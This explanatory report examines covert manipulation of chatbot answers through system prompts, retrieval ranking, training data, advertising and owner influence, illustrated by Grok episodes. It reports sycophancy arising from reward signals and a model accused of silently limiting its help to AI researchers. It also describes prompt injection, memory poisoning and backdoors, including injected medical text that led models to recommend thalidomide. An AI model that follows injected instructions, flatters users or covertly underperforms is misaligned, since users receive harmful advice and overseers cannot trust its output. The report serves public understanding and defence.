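# Deliberate manipulation of the answers AI systems give the public: whether it is a systemic risk, and how it is governed and debated

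## What does it mean to shift the answers an AI system gives?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions in ordinary language. Each uses a large language model, a statistical system that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. The model writes a reply by making these predictions one after another. People who used to type keywords into a search engine and pick from a page of links now often ask a chatbot a full question and read its single reply. A handful of companies run the chatbots that most people use.

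Anyone who can change a model, or the material it draws on, can change what a very large number of people read. "Shifted answers" is an informal label for replies that somebody has deliberately changed, without telling users, to serve someone else's ends.

### From the question to the reply

Suppose a tenant types "Which candidate in my district supports rent control?" a few weeks before a local election.

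Much of the reply took shape long before, in pretraining, the first stage of building a model. The developer runs the model through a huge collection of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. That text may not mention a candidate who declared in the spring, but the model's general picture of rent control comes from it, including what sort of politician tends to favour the policy and which words usually surround it. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes how both the people who publish the text and the developers who choose which text to use influence this stage. Developers do not usually disclose the full list of texts.

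Next, in post-training, the developer trains the model further on example replies and ratings it chooses, which shapes whether the model will name a candidate and whether it writes about "tenant protections" or "price controls". NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* follows Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter who had once brought up politics with ChatGPT and been flatly refused. In September 2026, ChatGPT offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose but declined to tell him how to vote. Johnson could not have known whether the difference came from post-training or something else.

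Another possible source is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator (whoever runs the chatbot) places ahead of the tenant's question, usually out of the user's sight. A sentence in the system prompt applies to every conversation, which is how Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, came to bring up South African politics in unrelated chats in 2025.

The next step is retrieval. The chatbot searches the web or a database, ranks the results and adds some of the documents to the question, and the model writes its reply from them. The answer to a question about a local race probably depends mostly on this step, and the search often finds little. Several voters told NPR that they rely on chatbots for the down-ballot contests that the press barely covers. Researchers use the term "data void" for a subject with so little reliable material that whoever publishes something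 on it supplies the answer.

The Washington Post article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) traced a ChatGPT error about Burke County, Georgia, to a site whose owner described himself as "just a guy with a laptop". Another site, the Ballot Brief, was among the sources that chatbots cited most. A former executive of the video platform Rumble runs it, largely with AI tools. Its founder told the Post that he draws on official sources and cares a great deal about accuracy. The Post's account contains no sign that he slants anything, but a site in that position could. A chatbot's operator also has control over its answers, since it decides which sources rank highest. Amazon told the Post that its Alexa assistant favours the Associated Press, Real Clear Politics and Ballotpedia for election questions. OpenAI and Anthropic have announced partnerships with Democracy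 Works, which supplies voting information.

Money can also affect what the tenant reads. An advertiser may buy a labelled box beside the reply, which the tenant can discount like any other advertisement. Payment that changes the wording of the reply itself, or the order in which it lists the candidates, is harder to discount. AI companies also pay publishers. Sadeddine and colleagues cite an estimate of $250 million over five years for OpenAI's licence to use News Corp's content. Nothing suggests that this deal influences any answers, but the tenant has no easy way to learn which publishers have such deals.

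The five places differ considerably in who can access them and how long a change lasts. The times below are typical.

| Where the change happens | Who controls it | How soon it reaches users | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The developer; indirectly, anyone who publishes on the web | Months, with the next newly trained model | The life of that model, and longer if the developer reuses the data |
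| Post-training | The developer | Days to months, with the next update | Until the developer trains the behaviour away |
| System prompt | The operator, which may be the developer or a business using its model | Minutes to hours | Until someone edits the text |
| Retrieval and source ranking | The operator, through its ranking; publishers, through their pages | Minutes for a ranking rule, hours to weeks for a new page | As long as the rule stands or the page ranks well |
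| Paid placement | The operator and whoever pays | Almost at once | As long as the payments continue |

Some methods of changing a chatbot's answers work quickly. After the Post's reporters contacted OpenAI and Amazon about errors in their chatbots' voter guides, both companies appeared to change how the chatbots handled such requests, and Amazon said it had paused Alexa's ability to make the guides. Both had a good reason, but a company could use the same controls for bad reasons.

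### What counts as a shifted answer

A change to an AI system's answers counts as manipulation only if it was deliberate, it was not disclosed to users, and it serves a purpose that users would not knowingly accept. The third condition excludes cases like spam filtering. Search companies use rules to rank junk pages low and keep those rules secret so that spammers cannot get round them, and hardly any user would object.

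Most wrong answers fail the first condition. To answer the tenant, a chatbot has to work out which district the tenant lives in, and chatbots are bad at this. Schaul and Duncan asked six of them for voter guides to addresses in every US county, more than 3,000 guides in all. In 48% of cases the chatbot did not name the address's congressional district, and when it did, it was wrong 22% of the time. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found in October that 13.9% of chatbots' answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. Anthropic, whose Claude did worst on the voting questions, objected that part of the testing used a programming interface where some of its safeguards may have been off. The researchers replied that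 a separate comparison with the web version had given similar results.

An error like this can lose someone a vote just as surely as a deliberate change could, but no one chose its direction. The man with the laptop corrected his site when he learned that it had Burke County in the wrong district.

Bias is harder to classify because it can favor one side without anyone intending it. A reporter for Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026) asked Claude about a campaign finance measure on the California ballot. Claude described the measure as giving candidates more funding choices, but the reporter, who had covered the subject for years, thought it was really about the influence of big money. Probably nobody at Anthropic wanted Claude's emphasis. Chatbots also tend to agree with whoever is typing, and Rafael Batista, who studies AI's influence at Johns Hopkins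 University, told NPR that a voter can come away more confident without having learned much. The distinction between accidental and deliberate bias is less clear when a company knows about a bias and leaves it alone because it is good for business. That looks like a decision, though it would be hard to prove.

An openly declared editorial line fails the second condition instead. If a tenants' union ran a chatbot that argued for rent control and said so at the top of the page, its answers would be deliberately slanted, but nobody would be deceived. A notice on page 30 of the terms of service would not be enough to prevent deception.

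Outsiders can rarely see a motive, and people who tilt an answer often believe they are improving it. This makes "malicious" a problematic word, though people who write about the subject often use it. *When LLMs Learn to Lie*, published in the computing society magazine Communications of the ACM, for example, has "bad actors" in its subtitle and names governments, businesses and political figures among those who could alter a model to sway opinion.

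Suppose that staff at a chatbot company, worried about the housing shortage, add a line to the system prompt telling the chatbot to begin any answer about rent control by noting that most economists think it reduces the supply of rental housing. The tenant in the earlier example would now read this first, despite having asked who supports the policy, not whether it works. The statement is defensible, and the staff gain nothing from adding it. They would say they were making the answers more accurate. But they did it deliberately and told no one, and a few weeks before a vote it helps one side.

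Calling these people malicious seems wrong, yet many tenants would feel used if they found out. Asking whether users would knowingly accept the change is more useful than asking about malice, but it doesn't settle everything, because a landlord in the same district might be delighted. A rough practical test is whether the company would be willing to print the instruction above the reply. If the staff would rather not, for reasons unrelated to keeping out spammers, the answer counts as shifted. Some cases will still be disputed.

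### How many people rely on these answers

The best figures on chatbot use are from the United States. For the Pew Research Center report *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February. They found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in the summer of 2024, and 24% used them daily. ChatGPT was the most used, at 44% of adults, followed by Gemini at 24% and Copilot at 17%.

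Pew's tables for that survey show that 42% of US adults, or more than 100 million people, use chatbots to search for information. NPR's October article misreported this as the share of chatbot users, which is 86%. For news, the figures are 13% of adults and 27% of chatbot users, and for medical advice, 20% and 42%. Even people who avoid chatbots see AI answers in search engines, where 60% of adults read the summaries above the results.

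Estimates of how many Americans use AI for election information vary widely depending on who runs the survey and how they ask. The National Conference on Citizenship, a US civic organisation, found in the autumn that two in five Americans had used AI this way, the figure that Schaul and Duncan cite. Lebanon 24's Arabic-language account, *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صناديق الاقتراع الأميركية.. 36% استشاروه بشأن المرشحين*, adds that the share who had used AI for at least one election task rose from 28% to 40%, and that the share using chatbots to learn about candidates for Congress or governor rose from 14% to 25% in two weeks. Only about 22% had much confidence that AI would be neutral about candidates. But Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), based on a survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October, puts the share using chatbots for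 information on that year's elections at 8%.

Wording probably explains a good part of this fivefold gap. Pew asked about chatbots and one set of elections, while the higher figure covers AI used for any of several tasks, which may include reading the summaries on a search page. Two other polls fit that reading. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found in April that 56% of adults never use chatbots for political information, so somewhat over 40% presumably do at least occasionally. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) found that 15% of registered voters polled in May planned to seek political information from chatbots. The 8% is the safer figure for people who knowingly consult a chatbot about an election, and even that is around 20 million adults. Of those, 76% wanted to know where candidates stand on the issues, which is what the tenant asked.

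Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, and reached 17% in the youngest age group. The survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Only 1% of people call AI their main source of news, and Press Gazette (2026) notes that use for news is not rising in the UK or the US. These figures suggest that most people do not yet get their news from chatbots.

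Reliance also depends on how much people check. Across the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from an AI answer to the original source, against 19% for search engines. Those figures include people who never use the tools. Only 9% used chatbots for news in those markets, so somewhat under half of chatbot news users say they click through regularly. Among users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Trust may matter most in health. A June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026) found that a quarter of Americans use chatbots to diagnose symptoms, and that nearly all of those who turn to them for health information find it at least somewhat helpful. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of US adults, found that many struggle to work out which information is true, and many feel unsure how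 to navigate it as AI spreads.

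## How does this differ from a jailbreak?

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a chatbot break its own rules. Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as help with a phishing email or a weapon, and a user who wants such help rewords the request until the chatbot complies. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test from the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons, defines a jailbreak as a prompt crafted to get past a system's safeguards and obtain output the system would normally refuse to give.

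A jailbreak affects one conversation and leaves everyone else's chatbot unchanged. The person in that conversation asked for the forbidden content and knows they got it. Manipulated answers reach people who asked an ordinary question and don't know that anyone has interfered. A jailbreak can still do great harm, because one conversation that yields usable instructions for a weapon could matter more than a million slanted answers about rent control.

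| | Jailbreak | Shifted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The user, against the developer's rules | Someone other than the user, such as the company, an employee or a publisher |
| Who is deceived | Nobody in the conversation, though the user may go on to deceive others with the output | The person who asked |
| How many conversations change | The user's own | Every conversation that depends on the changed rule, model or source |
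| How long the change lasts | Usually until the conversation ends | Until somebody removes it, which may take hours or the life of the model |
| Who could notice | The user at once, and the operator if it checks its logs | Whoever made the change or can inspect it; outsiders mostly by comparing many answers |
| What repairs it | Blocking the method or the user's account | Finding the change, undoing it and reaching people who have already relied on the answers |

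Jailbreaks can spread further than the table suggests. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems that some prompts also work on models they were not written for. Still, each person who copies such a prompt has chosen to use it.

NIST's catalogue also sorts attacks by their goal. Jailbreaks fall under "misuse enablement", which means getting round restrictions that a system's owner has placed on it. An "integrity violation" means forcing a system to work against its intended objectives and produce what the attacker wants. Shifted answers look like integrity violations, but they fit the definition poorly when the company itself makes the change, because the company sets the objectives. A rogue employee's edit to the system prompt would count as an attack, but the same edit made on the chief executive's orders probably wouldn't, even though the tenant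 asking about rent control would get the same answer.

Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, avoids this difficulty by asking whether the malicious party is the user, the company that provides the model, or whoever controls the outside data the system takes in. The same false claim can reach the public through any of them.

### One false claim, three culprits

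Take the claim that sunscreen causes cancer, and a company that would like people to believe it because it sells a "natural" sun oil.

The company could ask a chatbot to write an article making the claim. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 test of this on six chatbots, using six false health claims, including this one. The researchers sent each chatbot 30 direct requests and 60 that disguised their purpose. ChatGPT and Claude produced no disinformation. Gemini refused every direct request but complied with 58 of the 60 disguised ones. Copilot, Meta AI and Grok complied with roughly half or more of the direct requests. Copilot had refused all the direct requests in a similar test in 2023, so such results can date quickly.

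If the request succeeds, the company knows exactly what it has obtained. The request harms people who later read the article, and they may never use a chatbot. The chatbot's operator could have seen the request in its logs, and readers can judge the article by who published it.

Alternatively, the company could put text on its website that human visitors don't see but AI assistants read, instructing them to exaggerate the dangers of sunscreen. A mother asks her assistant to summarise the page and tell her whether to use sunscreen on her toddler. She has asked an honest question and broken no rule, but she and her child are harmed. The company will probably never learn who she is. She might have caught the hidden text by reading the page's underlying code, which hardly anyone does, or the operator might have caught it by scanning the page before the model read it.

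Now suppose the company pays someone at the chatbot's operator to add a line to the system prompt, so that every answer about sun protection exaggerates the risk of using it. According to *Artificial Insecurity*, a blog series by the digital rights organisation Access Now, hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about their health and wellbeing every week. If one in a thousand of them asked about sunscreen, at least 200,000 people a week would read the altered answer. Most would ignore it. A few would stop using sunscreen, and some of those might develop skin cancer decades later, with no way to connect it to a chatbot.

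A colleague who read the system prompt could have spotted the line, and so could an outsider who had saved last month's answers and compared them. Answers on other subjects wouldn't reveal the change because, as Rescorla points out, a provider can fairly easily make a model give false information in a few specific cases without affecting its general quality. Tampering with a model's training data could have a similar effect, and the review *Generative AI and health misinformation* cites experiments showing that medical models are vulnerable to this.

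### Instructions hidden in what the assistant reads

The trick on the sun-oil company's website is a prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions into material that an AI system will process and the system follows them. People have long confused this with jailbreaking, as Willison (2024), a programmer who writes a widely read blog, complained. According to NIST, the user carries out a jailbreak, whereas a third party carries out an indirect prompt injection, often with the user as the victim.

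Prompt injection works because a language model receives everything as one stream of text: the operator's instructions, the user's question and the web page. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the model makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data. The article gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve it. In a similar real case cited by Rescorla, a researcher in 2025 found 18 scientific papers with hidden notes asking AI reviewers for a favourable verdict, though nobody knows whether the notes worked.

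*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when hidden text reaches a model. The researchers simulated conversations between patients and three smaller commercial models in 12 medical scenarios, using software to insert extra text into the patient's messages. The models gave an unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 altered conversations, compared with 4 of 108 unaltered ones. In 75 of the altered conversations, the unsafe advice persisted two turns later. The researchers then tried three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models recommended thalidomide, a drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant patient in 14 of 15 attempts with hidden text in the conversation and in none without it.

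In this experiment, the researchers' code altered the messages on their way to the model. An assistant would first have to read a hostile web page, and the page's text would then have to get past the operator's filters, so the 14 in 15 figure doesn't estimate how often hostile pages succeed. It does suggest that injected text usually works once it reaches the model. Lee and colleagues say the resulting advice is hard to tell from the model's normal behaviour, and they recommend blocking the injection over filtering the advice afterwards.

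Nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection, and David C thinks there may never be one. He advises assuming that some attempts will succeed and limiting what the system can do, for example by not letting an assistant that reads strangers' emails use sensitive tools. This is little help to the mother asking about sunscreen, because the wording of the answer can harm her even if her assistant can't send an email or move money. Rescorla makes the same point about the hidden notes to reviewers, where restricting an assistant's actions does nothing to prevent a biased judgement.

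The mother's answer still meets all three conditions for a shifted answer. But a hostile page usually lacks reach, since it affects only people whose assistants read it. If a chatbot's search ranked the page first for every question about sunscreen, the page would come close to changing the default.

### What an assistant remembers about one user

Many assistants now keep notes about their users between conversations, such as preferences, past projects and standing instructions. Microsoft (2026) reports that companies have been trying to write to these notes without the user's knowledge, a practice it calls "AI recommendation poisoning". Over 60 days, its security researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, all designed to influence what an assistant remembered, for instance by having it treat the company as a trusted source.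 Many of the prompts sat behind buttons that offered an AI summary of a web page. Clicking the button would produce the summary and, if the attempt worked, also add an entry to the assistant's memory.

The companies were ordinary businesses, including health and financial services firms and a security vendor. The sun-oil company could easily have been one of them. The mother might click its summary button in April, then ask her assistant in July which sun protection is best for a toddler. Nothing in the July conversation would look suspicious, and she would probably have forgotten the click.

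Microsoft counted attempts, not successes, and says that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. In several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Microsoft also sells software for detecting such links, so it has some interest in making the threat sound serious. *Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild could swing enterprise cloud* (de Wet, 2026) reports that the engineer behind one of the tools for making these buttons replied that "remember" was never meant to be coercive. That may well be sincere, since companies have always wanted customers to remember them, but here they made the request to the customer's assistant, and the customer didn't see it.

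Memory tampering changes many conversations, all with the same person. A popular button that plants memories could still affect thousands of people by altering each person's assistant separately, without changing the chatbot itself. Most assistants let users read and delete stored memories, so users can fix the problem themselves, which is rare for manipulated answers. But they have to suspect something first, and Microsoft doubts that many would know where to look. The operator can block suspicious links, but planted memories are harder to remove because they look much like preferences the user really expressed.

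### Why a good jailbreak score says little

Developers reduce jailbreaks through refusal training, a part of post-training, and outsiders check the results with tests like the one from MLCommons. Maple and colleagues sent 264 hazardous requests to eight models with public weights, first unaltered and then altered by known jailbreak methods. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

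In that test, the attacker can only write a prompt. Maple and colleagues exclude tampering with training data and changes to the model's weights, and their attacker has no access to the system prompt. These limits are sensible for a study of jailbreaks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks against AI agents, uses "jailbreak" more broadly and covers attacks through outside documents and an agent's memory. But the attacker it mainly considers still can't modify the system prompt or the model.

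None of this would affect the mother's question about sunscreen. Refusal training teaches a model how to handle forbidden requests, and hers is innocent. The altered reply also might not break any rule in the MLCommons jailbreak test, which covers eleven kinds of harm, including violent crime, hate and defamation, but not bad medical advice or a slanted account of a ballot measure. Filtering for false content doesn't solve this either. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a 2026 study by Omar and colleagues that sent 3.4 million prompts to 20 models and found that existing safety filters could not reliably tell true medical claims from fabricated ones written in familiar clinical language.

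Both of the medical experiments above tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. Modi and colleagues got no disinformation from it in 90 attempts. When Lee and colleagues slipped hidden text into the conversation, it recommended thalidomide to a pregnant patient in four of five attempts. The comparison is loose, because five attempts are very few and the public website that Modi's team used may have had filters that Lee's setup lacked. Even so, the model's resistance to users who asked for falsehoods did not protect a patient who wanted accurate advice.

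Refusal training may even help someone who changes the rules a model follows. It teaches a model to stick to its developer's rules when a user pushes against them, and a model that has learned this well should stick to the new rules too. NIST lists training models to give more weight to instructions from more trusted sources as one defence against prompt injection. This ought to make it harder for a web page to override the system prompt, but also harder for a user to argue the chatbot out of a line that someone has planted in that prompt.

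### Where the two problems overlap

Jailbreaks and manipulation of the answers a model gives the public can exploit the same weakness. If a model can't firmly separate its operator's instructions from other text, it can be manipulated by a user's cleverly worded prompt or by a web page that contains the same words. NIST lists jailbreaks among the methods that attackers can use in indirect prompt injection to replace the operator's instructions with their own. Someone who tampers with training data can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular word or phrase, and NIST notes that a backdoor can act as a universal jailbreak for anyone who knows the phrase.

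A bad jailbreak score is therefore also a reason to worry that outsiders could manipulate a model's answers. If a user can defeat the model's rules by rewording a few sentences, a hostile web page probably can too. A good score is weaker evidence that the model resists such manipulation, as the results for Claude suggest, and it is almost no evidence of whether the operator might manipulate the answers itself.

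Getting a chatbot to act against its operator's wishes can also help the public. Rescorla describes several well-known cases in which researchers got chatbots to print their system prompts. This would reveal a line about sunscreen planted in the prompt, but not a change to the training data or to the ranking of sources.

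## Who inside or above an AI company can change its answers?

The sun-oil company in the last section had to pay someone to put its line into a chatbot's system prompt. An AI company's owner can order such a line, an engineer with the right access can add it, and a government can make it a condition of doing business. Most of the well-documented cases concern Grok. This may be because Grok answers in public on X, Musk's social network, where a strange reply can reach thousands of people within minutes, and not because xAI behaves worse than its rivals.

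### Grok from February to July 2025

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025. About a week later, as VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* describes, an X user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of its instructions. One line told the model to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok could still search for who spreads misinformation, but it had to discard any page that named its owner or the US president.

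Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports his explanation that an employee who had come from OpenAI added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help. Babuschkin said that Musk had no part in it and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) quotes him calling it "obviously not in line with our values". The line is unlikely to have been in Grok 3's public prompt for more than about a week. Babuschkin reasonably thought the episode showed the value of leaving prompts open to inspection. But if his account is right, a system's answers can be changed in an owner's favor without an order from the owner, as long as someone on the staff guesses what the owner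 would like and nobody else has to approve the change.

At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody at xAI changed Grok's instructions again. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk often posts about, in replies about baseball, video games and the streaming service Max. Newsday (2025) reports that Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got a reply about attacks on white farmers. A chatbot's replies normally vary, but these kept making nearly identical points. Golbeck concluded that someone had written the response into Grok and had mistakenly made it appear far too often.

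Users noticed within hours, and xAI fixed the problem the same day. Late the next day the company said that an employee, whom it did not name, had breached its policies by directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and to stop staff from changing them without review, because the existing review had been easy to circumvent. It also promised round-the-clock monitoring, Gonzales reports in eWeek. Soon afterwards Grok gave answers doubting that the Nazis killed six million Jews. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, the company attributed this to the same change.

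These measures did not prevent the worst episode. In early July, Musk said that an update had improved Grok significantly. Fortune (2025) found new lines in the prompt telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler", in some cases without provocation.

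xAI's explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reprints, was that a code update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions. They ran for 16 hours before xAI switched the chatbot off. One told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering, and a third to sound human and engaging. The combination made Grok echo the extremists it was replying to. xAI removed the old code, reworked the system and published the new prompt.

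Probably nobody at xAI wanted those posts, so they don't count as shifted answers. But they show how poorly even the operator can predict the effect of a few sentences of instructions. xAI had to remove instructions and test the result to learn which lines had caused the posts. Anyone who secretly adds a line faces the same uncertainty, with less freedom to test the effect.

xAI released Grok 4 in the same week. Jeremy Howard, a computer scientist, asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Grok 4 displays some of its reasoning as it works, and Gizmodo's *Researchers find Grok 4 checking Elon Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions* describes what Howard saw: a caption that read "Considering Elon Musk's views", references to 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages, and then the answer "Israel". The Decoder reports similar searches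 for questions about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment.

On his first attempt, Willison (2025), in *Grok*, got the same result as Howard, but for another user Grok looked up its own past statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, the model searched more widely and set out both sides in a table. The system prompt, which Grok would repeat on request, did not mention Musk. Willison's best guess was that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and so consulted Musk's opinions when asked for its own.

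On 15 July, xAI gave much the same explanation. It added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok (Willison, 2025). The behaviour had lasted about a week. If xAI is right, nobody planned it, so these weren't shifted answers either, though some users unknowingly read replies modelled on Musk's posts.

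### Quieter changes, and how far they went

The New York Times put a standard set of political questions to successive versions of Grok. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left. According to heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, the rightward drift had started in May. The first update after the "MechaHitler" posts moved the answers sharply left, and xAI reversed that within days.

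The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* attributes most of the change in those answers to short prompt edits, which are quick and cheap. Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. After an edit in July, Grok's answer to the Times was that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016.

The results also suggest that an owner can't choose a model's answer on every subject. *AI's Political Architecture*, from Free Systems, describes a separate study in which Americans rated how the major models released by late summer 2025 answered contentious political questions. They judged Grok the most left-wing, so months of public effort by Grok's owner had not made its answers reliably match his views. This is consistent with the Times' results, since a model can move right and still be to the left of where its owner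 wants it, and the two projects used different questions and versions.

By 2026, xAI was advertising Grok's slant. A spokesperson told Fox News (*Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*) that Grok 4.20 was "the only non-woke AI in existence", engineered to pursue "maximum truth". Users who choose Grok for that reason know something about its slant, but calling the slant "truth" only partly discloses it. Musk also has an encyclopedia, Grokipedia, which Grok writes. Ryan McGrady, a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told the Columbia Journalism Review that Musk seemed to be building a "centrally controlled knowledge production system". Someone who owns both a chatbot and a reference work can change the chatbot's answers by editing the reference work.

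In October 2026, two weeks before the US midterm elections, the research studio Convovo tested Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Its lead, the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, used the models' developer interface (API) with web search on. The prompt asked whom to vote for in a given race and demanded one name. According to *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the published data, the main sample had 479 races, and Convovo asked each model about each race three times. GPT picked a major-party candidate in 1,111 answers, and 1,082 of those (97%) were for the Democrat. Grok picked a major-party candidate in 1,038 answers, and 952 of those (92%) were for the Republican. The percentages exclude refusals, and each model refused more than 300 times.

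Parikh then turned search off for 30 races, at the request of the news site TechCrunch. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that GPT still chose the Democrat in 24, while Grok refused in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. In a follow-up on all 479 races, again without search but with the candidates' names supplied, Grok refused every time in 441. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is in its weights, the internal numbers set by training, while Grok's depends on what it searches for and finds. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers, the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%, and X in 41%.

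None of this is evidence that anyone chose the result. Grok's lean could come from a search tool that relies heavily on X, and GPT's from the text it learned from or the ratings OpenAI used. The consumer versions of both chatbots declined to recommend anyone when asked the same question, and OpenAI objected that the test doesn't reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. Parikh says that simple prompts got round those refusals and produced much the same picks. The finding most relevant to hidden control is that every request to Grok's API carried about 1,240 extra tokens, or chunks of text, that the researchers could neither see nor remove, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*. That is enough for several hundred words of instructions, which may be entirely routine. But outsiders had no way to review them, although xAI had promised in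 May 2025 to let the public review Grok's prompts.

Anthropic, like xAI, has faced suspicion. In June 2026, a Fortune headline reported an accusation of "secret sabotage" over Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, which silently limited its capabilities for AI researchers and developers. Giving weaker help is different from slanting a fact, but a user who isn't told about the limit will assume the weaker answer is the model's best.

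### An accident that reached everyone

A single release can change a chatbot's tone for millions of users at once, as OpenAI found in April 2025. On 25 April, it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the model flatter its users. The updated model praised poor business ideas and, in one widely shared exchange, congratulated someone who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI said at the time that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

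OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In post-training, developers use reward signals to score a model's replies so that it learns which to favour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them, and the new signal weakened the one that had kept flattery in check.

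The update had passed OpenAI's usual checks. It scored well on automated tests, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, so it had to weigh the testers' concerns against the good results, and it decided to release the update. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

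Users caught the problem over the following weekend and posted screenshots. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April as a stopgap and began restoring the old version of the model the next day, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for flattery and said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. This flaw appeared on every subject, and OpenAI had every reason to find it. But a bias on one ballot measure would probably not have affected the test scores or made the testers uneasy.

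### Advertisers

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it promised that advertisements would not influence answers, that they would be labelled and appear separately, and that advertisers would not see users' conversations. It also said it would keep advertisements away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

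Outsiders can easily check whether an advertisement is labelled, but they can't easily check whether advertising influences an AI system's answers. OpenAI announced in the summer that it would also sell advertisements in Europe. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to publish a searchable archive of its advertisements, cover its advertising system in a formal risk assessment and give approved researchers access to data (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

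The archive will show who paid for which advertisement and when, but not the ordinary answers that appeared above the advertisements. To test the promise, a researcher could ask ChatGPT thousands of questions about, say, running shoes before and after a shoe company's campaign began, and compare the answers. OpenAI updates its models often, so a difference might come from an update rather than the advertising. The researcher would also need to track answers about brands that didn't advertise.

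Commercial bias would be harder to detect if it came from training rather than from a deal over particular answers. The flattery update came from training on a signal that looked harmless. Similarly, if a company trained a model on a measure that rose with advertising revenue, such as how often users went on to click, the answers might drift towards products without anyone having asked for it. Nothing suggests that OpenAI trains its models on such a measure.

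Content deals are another way money could influence answers. GPT's most frequent sources in Convovo's test included the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, and IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI has partnerships with all three. This overlap doesn't show that the deals affected the sources' ranking, because all three are obvious places to look for election news and the model also relied on Wikipedia.

### Governments

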